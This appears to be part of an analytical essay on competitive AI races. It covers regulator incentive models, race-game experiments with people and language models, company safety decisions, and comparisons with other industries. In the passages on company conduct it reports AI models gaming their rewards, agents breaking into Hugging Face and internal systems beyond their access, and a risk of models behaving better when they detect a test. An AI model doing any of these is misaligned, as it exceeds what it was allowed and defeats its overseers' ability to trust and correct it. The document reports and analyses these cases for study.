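The models so far assume that the regulator enforces the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) lets regulators choose whether to enforce them. In this model, regulators receive funding when people use AI, whether or not they have checked it. Enforcement costs them money and earns them nothing, so they always do better without it, however severe the penalties for developers. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), a related model of users and developers, unsafe development can persist or even take over when enforcement is weak.

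A government could reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. The regulator's gain from enforcing the rules is then

(share of people using AI) × (share of developers that are unsafe) × (reward − cost of punishing) − cost of enforcement.

Suppose everyone uses AI, enforcement costs 1, and the regulators' reward is 5 after subtracting the cost of punishing. Regulators then enforce the rules only while more than 20% of developers are unsafe. Below that share, the cost of enforcement exceeds the reward they can expect, so they stop before the problem is fully solved.

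In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, outcomes improve when users avoid AI systems whose regulator has a bad reputation. Regulators then lose funding if they are lax, so they have a reason to enforce the rules even if every developer is safe. This requires users to know the regulator's record and care about it. They may care if a product could cheat them, but they have less reason to give up a useful product because it endangers strangers.

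Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, find the same weakness in bounties for government-licensed private regulators, which AI companies would have to hire. In their model, companies see how thorough their regulator is before deciding how careful to be. Suppose thorough checks cost the regulator 1 per company and are enough to make companies act safely. Even with a bounty of 4 for each unsafe company caught, a thorough regulator loses 1 per company because it has no unsafe companies to catch. A lax regulator loses nothing, so regulators choose to be lax and companies neglect safety.

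Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator unless it missed unsafe behaviour it should have found. With a payment of 4, a thorough regulator earns 3, while a lax one earns nothing if the government discovers what it missed. Unless a failure could do a lot of harm to outsiders, the payment shouldn't be too generous, because regulators would then also slow companies down where the risk is low.

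This scheme only works if the government can find the regulator's mistakes before they cause a disaster, so the government still needs its own experts. The model also has 50 regulators that copy whichever of them does best, whereas a country may have only one agency for frontier AI. That agency would have no competitors to copy or lose business to, but it would face the same problem with bounties. If its budget depended on the number of violations it found, it would lose money by preventing them.

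## Experiments on people and AI agents in race games

The models described so far assume that firms either work out their best reply or copy whoever is doing well. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on AI companies, so researchers have paid people to play simplified races and, more recently, have used AI models as players.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and matched them in anonymous pairs. In a game based on Han and colleagues' model, each player represented a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round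 on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only the players who won or tied then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. Their risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the condition.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to help explain how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

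In the 10% condition, the figure was 64%. The difference is hard to interpret because Fernández Domingos and Han added this condition months after running the others, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. The difference is not statistically significant in their regressions, which control for age, sex and nationality.

Players who cared only about money should have responded to the risk much more. The table shows what a player could expect to earn if both players picked one action and stuck to it.

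| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. The games at 60% and 90% are assurance games. At 60%, Safe is the better choice if a player is at least 68% sure that the rival will play Safe, and at 90% it is better if the player is at least 3% sure.

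But players could also mix the two actions, and the rules made a little corner-cutting very attractive. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, choosing Unsafe once puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% condition, that one choice carries only a 10% risk, so the player expects 99 instead of 59. Critics noticed the same feature in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where any lead, however small, always wins.

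### Reacting to the rival

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players, excluding the first round. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the findings are more likely to be flukes than a confirmed prediction would be.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival did. If a player's own last choice was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen it (a coefficient of 0.607). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it 65% of the time. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect just missed statistical significance.

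The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had last chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. This result is barely significant, and not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. For players who had last chosen Unsafe, being further ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. These results are hard to interpret partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so a lead partly reflects past risk-taking.

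Similarly, the regressions can't show that the rival's last move caused the player's next move, because the rival was partly reacting to what the player had done earlier.

The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because nobody developed the technology alone or for a smaller prize. Setbacks hurt only the winner, who lost money, whereas the case for regulation rests largely on harm to outsiders.

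The exemption for losers also matters, because a player who was behind earned more each round by choosing Unsafe and risked nothing unless they caught up. Real companies that trail their rivals can still cause a disaster and suffer losses from it. The players were also individuals spending about 20 minutes on a website, with no shareholders, lawyers or reputation to think about.

### Experiments that varied the competition

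Other researchers have varied the competition, though not in races to build a dangerous technology. In *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), 45 research teams each designed an experiment to test whether competition changes moral behaviour, usually measured by cheating, generosity or gifts to charity. Across 18,123 participants, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect. The results varied a lot between designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition improved behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. This variation is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single experiment, including the AI race experiment.

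The effect on risk-taking can be much larger. In *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), 192 Norwegian students played tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. Each player started a round with 100 units and could bet any number of them in a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. The player with the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize. In a group of four, someone who bets less than the others wins whenever all three of them lose their bets. If they all bet, this happens 51% of the time, which is a better chance of winning the prize than a player gets by gambling too.

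The students gambled anyway, and they bet more when there was more competition:

| Tournament | Average bet |
|---|---|
| Two players | 18 |
| Four players | 37 |
| Four players, told the winner's total after each round | 51 |

A high winning total in one round also led the other players to bet more in the next. They saw how well the winner had done but not how many gamblers had lost. AI companies may be in a similar position when a rival's risky launch succeeds, because they hear less about the shortcuts that failed.

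Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared contests between two players with contests among eight, and contests that the best performer always wins with contests where luck also counts. Players were especially likely to take more risks when there were more players and performance mattered more. This fits the race models, where extra competitors and a more decisive lead both usually increase the danger. But people may also gamble because they enjoy it. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024) found signs of this, and suggests that contest incentives might crowd out some of the taste for risk.

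Patent-race experiments are older and measure spending on research instead of safety. Some contradict the idea that falling behind makes people race harder. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), players invested most when they were tied, less when they led and least when they trailed. An earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind, contrary to the theory it tested.

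The difference probably comes from the cost of catching up. In a patent race, a trailing player has to pay for extra effort and may decide it isn't worth the money. In the AI race game, the faster option also paid better. A real company saves money by cutting tests but has to spend a lot to buy more chips, so one that falls behind might cut its safety work and still give up on the race for scale.

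### AI models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had several language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) play Fernández Domingos and Han's game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe, alongside the human figures.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
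| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano's averages look similar to people's, but its sequences of moves look different. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven and Claude Opus 5 used only two, while over half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them.

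Adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

The models' instructions mattered far more. Pham and colleagues asked each model to play an executive and changed a sentence describing how willing that executive was to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

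Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and old model by 2026 standards, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. Its rate of Unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33% depending on the story used to present the same game. Stronger models may well make fewer mistakes, but a sensible-looking move doesn't prove that the model understood the game.

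Other studies have had language models play the roles in a regulatory system. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a developer, a regulator and a user in a game much like Alalawi and colleagues' model. In some games, users could base their decision on the regulator's reputation.

In single-round games, the reputation option had opposite effects on the two models. With GPT-4o, it generally led to trusting users, safe developers and strict regulators. With Mistral Large, users mostly refused the product, developers broke the rules and regulators let them. A government using these games to decide whether to publish regulators' records could therefore get either answer, depending on the model. Over ten rounds of the original game, which lacked the reputation option, GPT-4o's developers and regulators became less cooperative,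 while Mistral Large's became less cooperative at first and then recovered.

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added journalists and other commentators, who could investigate developers or regulators before advising users. The payoffs in their game imply that a commentator whose advice people follow will investigate only if

cost of investigating < chance of being wrong without it × (reputation gained by being right + reputation lost by being wrong).

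They conclude that good reporting can partly substitute for regulation, provided that commentators have enough incentive to produce it. This conclusion depends mainly on the payoffs and would be just as plausible without the language models.

These simulations are weak evidence about companies. A model playing a developer has no investors and no money to lose, and its answers vary with the wording and the choice of model. Its training data probably also includes a good deal of writing about AI races, so it may repeat what people say about them. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that training data shaped their results. The simulations are more useful as evidence about the AI models themselves, which would matter if companies or governments let them make such decisions.

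### How conditional people really are

To interpret their results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. If players nearly always switch to whichever strategy earns more, the model predicts that they will choose Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk, but people's choices changed far less between levels.

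The model fits better if its players hardly respond to money. In the best-fitting version, a player comparing two strategies picks the better one only 62% of the time, even when it earns 50 units more. That much randomness pulls any prediction towards the middle, so the better fit is weak evidence for the four strategies.

People in the experiment responded to their rivals, but less strongly than models of repeated races assume. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pacing because each is certain that speeding up would start a permanent race. The players were only somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival did. A company facing rivals like these would have less reason to fear retaliation for cheating, but a single lapse would also be less likely to end everyone's restraint.

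Restraint may also weaken towards the end of a race. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 patent-race experiment by Silipo in which players could cooperate. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. If AI companies behave the same way, voluntary cooperation will be least reliable when they think the prize is close.

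## What AI companies have done under competition

AI companies stake billions, while the volunteers in the AI race experiment stood to win or lose a few pounds, so the companies' conduct is better evidence about racing. However, nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in 2026 without competitors. The table lists five decisions that changed how careful a company was or promised to be.

| Date | Decision | Company's reason | Did it cite rivals? |
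|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them | The rival would already have raised the risk for everyone | Yes, but named none |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | A lone pause could leave the least careful companies in front | Yes, but named none |
| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public | The model is too good at exploiting software flaws | Only to warn that others would soon have similar models |
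| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | Security and monitoring had to catch up with its models | No |
| August 2026 | Anthropic announces a pause in some training and testing | Its models had gained unauthorized access to real computers | No |

Both companies cited competitors to explain why they were promising less. When they took precautions, they talked mainly about the danger. These explanations may have been honest, but a company that wanted to cut safety work for its own reasons would also blame its rivals. What the companies gave up, and when, is therefore more useful to examine than the reasons they gave.

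### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptably low. It removed that promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if one company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

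Anthropic acknowledged in the same passage that this had not happened yet. It changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, as a firm in an assurance game would. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

Anthropic (2026) blamed the political climate and the difficulty of telling when a model had become dangerous, as well as competition. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but they took so long that stronger models were out before the trials ended. Slower development would have made the results more useful.

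Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, though only for models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

- If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay for as long as it takes to match them.

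Neither of Anthropic's promises applies in a close race with one careless rival. Both also require a lot of evidence, which is harder to get with each additional rival. Anthropic has not promised to wait when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing.

The change may be smaller than it looks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise had an escape clause. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from weaker future safeguards than before and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and if they were right, it gave up a promise it would not have kept.

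They also describe a flaw in the old policy. If crossing a threshold meant a costly pause, Anthropic had a reason not to find that it had crossed one. A law that relied on companies' own tests would give every company the same reason.

Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because three months left too little time for thorough work. In May 2025, the month it put a stricter security standard into force, it narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It did not mention rivals in explaining either change. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by July 8 and kept the appendix on competitors.

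OpenAI had made its own promises conditional ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

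These conditions rule out the endless undercutting in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, because OpenAI could never lower its standards below the rival's. But one careless company could still lead several careful ones to lower their standards almost to its own level. The condition about overall risk might not stop them, since each could argue that the careless company had already created most of the risk. A common rule would address this by raising the standards of the least careful company.

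The same update dropped persuasion from the risks the framework covers. Fortune (2025) described this as a move from compulsory to voluntary testing of whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigns, and did not present the change as a response to rivals.

### Less time for tests

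In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its testers only days to assess new models. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some of them thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One tester called the shorter schedule "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

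Four days later, OpenAI gave a different account of its testing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep pace, though experts would still examine some risks in depth. A small improvement to a familiar model probably needs less testing than a new model. But the Financial Times' sources also described less thorough tests and fewer resources, which automation doesn't fully explain.

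That spring, Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before publishing the safety report, and the first version of the report had few details. A late report prevents outsiders from checking a company's tests before the public starts using the model, though it doesn't prove that the company skipped any.

The best evidence that development outran safety checks comes from Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic trains models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. By spring 2026, the company was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them. Some tasks let the model cheat, and human reviewers dismissed some of the automated warnings. Anthropic had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this might teach a model to hide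 what it is thinking.

Anthropic didn't say why it was producing tasks so quickly. Competition is an obvious possibility, but a company without rivals would also want better models to sell.

### When companies held back

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to these practice tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and repaired those before using them again. In February, it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. Starting in April, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams met the conditions for returning to their previous work by early summer.

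These were real costs, and Anthropic accepted most of them months before any break-ins by its models became public. But much of the security work also protected customer data and the models from theft. A company has commercial reasons to pay for that protection, so the work is little evidence of how it would handle a danger mainly to people with no connection to the company.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is better evidence, because the people at risk were mostly outside the company. Anthropic announced on April 7 that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. It gave 11 partner organizations and more than 40 others access to the model, including up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair their software before any public sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists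 Google, a direct competitor, among the partners. Willison (2026), an independent developer, judged the restriction necessary in the blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*.

Nine weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same kind of model. It passes requests for help with hacking or dangerous biology to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's previous top models and, by Anthropic's account, beat its competitors on every benchmark. Anthropic had therefore delayed public sales without losing its lead, and it could charge a premium when sales began. It continued to develop more capable models in the meantime.

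On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Separately, on August 7, OpenAI had decided that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach "Critical", the highest danger level in its framework.

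Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the pause was OpenAI's first in development over safety and that work on customer products continued. OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing once a model reached the Critical level, so a voluntary rule seemed to have some force. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in.

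The new monitoring may matter more than the two-week pause because its cost continues for as long as OpenAI keeps it in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 16 days after announcing the pause. It had built the model with its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That month, OpenAI also said it had met a target, set the previous autumn, of having an AI system that could work as a research intern by September (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki page.

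Anthropic announced its own pause on August 31. For several weeks, it had stopped cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. By the time of the announcement, it had resumed most of this work with better monitoring. It found three of its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure in July had prompted it to look. This is some evidence for a race to the top, since one company's openness led a rival to examine itself and publish what it found.

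Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). His objection fits the assurance game, because a rival that can't predict or verify a pause has little reason to pause too.

### What customers and investors reward

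A company's safety commitments can bring in business. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Over the next few days Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

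But Anthropic lost the department as a customer when it refused, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the department's classified networks within hours. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought its contract left wide room for military use. The downloads are also weak evidence about safety testing, because people who approve of a stand against surveillance may not know how thoroughly a company tests its models.

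Business customers can judge more, and they have more to lose from an AI agent that damages their systems. Limited releases let companies serve them early while keeping a dangerous model from everyone else. Anthropic planned to charge its Mythos partners $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, once their free use ran out. Semafor reported that OpenAI offered Astra to businesses first so they could fix weaknesses in their software. A limited release costs a company much less than not selling the model at all, which may be why both companies chose it.

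The influence of investors is harder to judge. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars, which gave them reason both to look safe and to keep growing. Nolan thought they were competing to show concern about safety without slowing so much that customers left. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. If safety was the reason, the delay is a larger sacrifice than a two-week pause, but companies also postpone share sales when they expect a poor price.

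Liability could add to the pressure, since a company can sue the developer of an AI agent that damages its systems. The known costs so far look too small to deter a company of OpenAI's size. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, though its total costs are unknown.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to prevent a repeat. Its agents broke into its internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The market gives a company good reason to prevent failures like this, which hurt and embarrass it. The market gives much less protection against harm that nobody can trace to a particular model, or a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

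### The charge against Anthropic

The week after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI, told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives". He thought Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. He argued that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

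In its February policy, Anthropic defends itself by arguing that a careful company that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research, while less careful companies carried on. The models give this argument some support. In the budget example based on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the risk barely falls if one of five equal firms drops out. The risk could rise if that firm were more careful than the others.

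That is a reason for Anthropic to stay in the industry, but not necessarily to develop models as fast as it can. A company could stay close enough to the frontier to do useful research without trying to lead. Every company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and if they all do, they all keep racing. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee every frontier developer. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should, by this logic, have pushed harder for regulation.

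### Did competition cause it?

Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the difficulty of slowing down alone, Axios reported. They know the companies from the inside but can't know what their employers would do without rivals. Comparing how a company behaves when rivals are close and when they are not can provide some evidence.

OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 when it had a comfortable lead, but reportedly gave its testers only days after several companies had caught up. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public when it seemed to be ahead. Both cases fit the models of competitive racing, in which a leader can be more cautious. But OpenAI had also automated many of its tests by 2025, and Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous, so each company might have made the same choice with a different lead.

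Astra is harder to explain as racing. Semafor described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative, yet the company held back its most important model for weeks. It announced its pause before Anthropic had made its own public, so it was not simply responding to a rival's restraint. What had happened may have frightened its managers. They may also have calculated that another break-in would hurt the company more than a late release, especially before a share sale. If so, fear of a public failure can outweigh the pressure to race, at least for a few weeks after an accident.

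A company with no rivals would still hurry somewhat, because it would want to start earning from a finished model and would not pay for all the harm the model might do. An agreement between companies to slow down together would not fix that part of the problem.

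## Competition and safety in other industries

Some other fields allow better comparisons than AI does, because people doing the same job face different amounts of competition or because the law changed on a known date. The table shows how these fields differ from AI.

| | Is the harm visible? | Can anyone undo a failure? | How fast does the product change? | Do regulators know what to test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
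| Protein research | Yes, in standard quality scores | Yes, by repeating the experiment | Slowly | No regulator, but scientists agree on the scores |
| Car emissions tests | Not to the driver | Partly, by retesting the car | Slowly | Yes |
| Airliners | Yes | No | Over years | Mostly, but they can miss problems in new systems |
| Medicines | Often only in large trials | Regulators can withdraw a drug, but injuries may last | Hardly at all after approval | Yes, for a stated illness |
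| Frontier AI | Sometimes | Sometimes, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded | Every few months | Only partly |

### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures in a public archive that scores each one on objective measures, such as how well it fits the experimental data. They estimated each project's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite the structure, using only what a team would have known before starting.

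They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of this ranking with projects at the 10th. The more important projects were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

The quality gap might arise partly because important proteins are harder to work on. When Hill and Stein adjusted for each protein's size and complexity, the gap shrank by only 10%. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs, so they have less reason to care about being first. If difficulty explained the whole gap, quality on important proteins should have fallen equally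 in both kinds of lab. It fell by about 0.3 standard deviations in the public groups and almost 0.7 in the others. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.4 to competition and consider that a cautious estimate, since the public groups may also care a little about being first.

Their third test was an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some, at random, that a rival team was almost certainly doing the same work. Those scientists planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for scientists who expected no rival. The scientists told of a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of quality control. A larger survey in other sciences gave similar results. People may not do what they say in a survey, but project difficulty can't explain the difference because the scientists were assigned at random.

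The reward for winning these races is fairly modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations, which leaves the winner with about 56% of the two teams' combined citations. Losing teams were also less likely to publish in top journals, so the citation gap understates what they lost. Still, a first-mover advantage evidently doesn't have to be enormous to make people hurry.

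Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, judging by the best version of each structure that scientists eventually deposited. But improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, which costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. They don't subtract any benefit from having the first version sooner.

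A poor protein structure can mislead other researchers, but it does no direct damage before researchers replace it with a better one. Some AI failures are similar, such as a chatbot that gives bad answers until the next update. But an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers can do damage directly, before anyone fixes the agent.

The public groups were more careful because their funders paid them for something other than winning, not because of any law. They also deposited their structures more than a year sooner than other labs on average, largely because they rarely stopped to write a paper. This is some support for the cautious public AI developer that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues considered, though a protein-mapping group doesn't have to keep up with rivals who spend billions on chips.

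### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of the test. Garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by being lenient. Drivers whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return the next year, and a loyal customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood, and found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of cars fail, about one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. That adds up to at least 39,000 cars over the four years.

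Areas with many garages might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked at garages that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and electricity companies. These garages have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when there were more garages nearby. New garages, most of which soon close, responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones. Bennett and colleagues still warn that they can't be certain of the cause, because garages choose where to open.

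The most useful result for policy is that competition raised pass rates mainly where the testing rules made faults easier to hide. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the memory of the car's computer, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks in cars built from 1996 to 2000 and only one in newer cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points among the older cars but had almost no effect among the newer ones.

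A test that was harder to fake seems to have stopped competition from corrupting the results, without closing any garages. The comparison is imperfect because older cars fail more often, which gives garages more failures to hide. Ordinary enforcement had not been enough, even though the state audited every garage at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences that year.

For AI, this mainly suggests that outside evaluators may compete by being lenient if developers can choose who tests their models. A government could assign the evaluators itself or require tests that are hard to fake. Such tests are harder to design for AI than for vehicle emissions, where people largely agree on which pollutants matter.

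Volkswagen installed devices in its cars that detected when a laboratory was testing them and changed how the cars behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes later research that compared emissions on the road with the strictness of standards and the strength of competition, and found that stronger competition led to more cheating. An AI model that recognises a test could also behave better than usual, even if nobody designed it to.

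### Airlines after deregulation

The airline industry is the best evidence that an industry can be both competitive and safe. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling fares and routes but kept its safety rules, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. Many people feared that airlines would spend less on maintenance and training.

*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the research, found that accident rates kept falling at about the same pace after airline deregulation as before. Large airlines had 54% fewer accidents per million departures in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by even more. Airlines sent engines to the workshop less often, but the engines were no more likely to shut down, so the old maintenance schedules may have been wasteful.

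New airlines are a possible exception. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying was 1 in 870,000 flights on new airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, in one accident each, and most studies that count all accidents find that new airlines do no worse than established ones.

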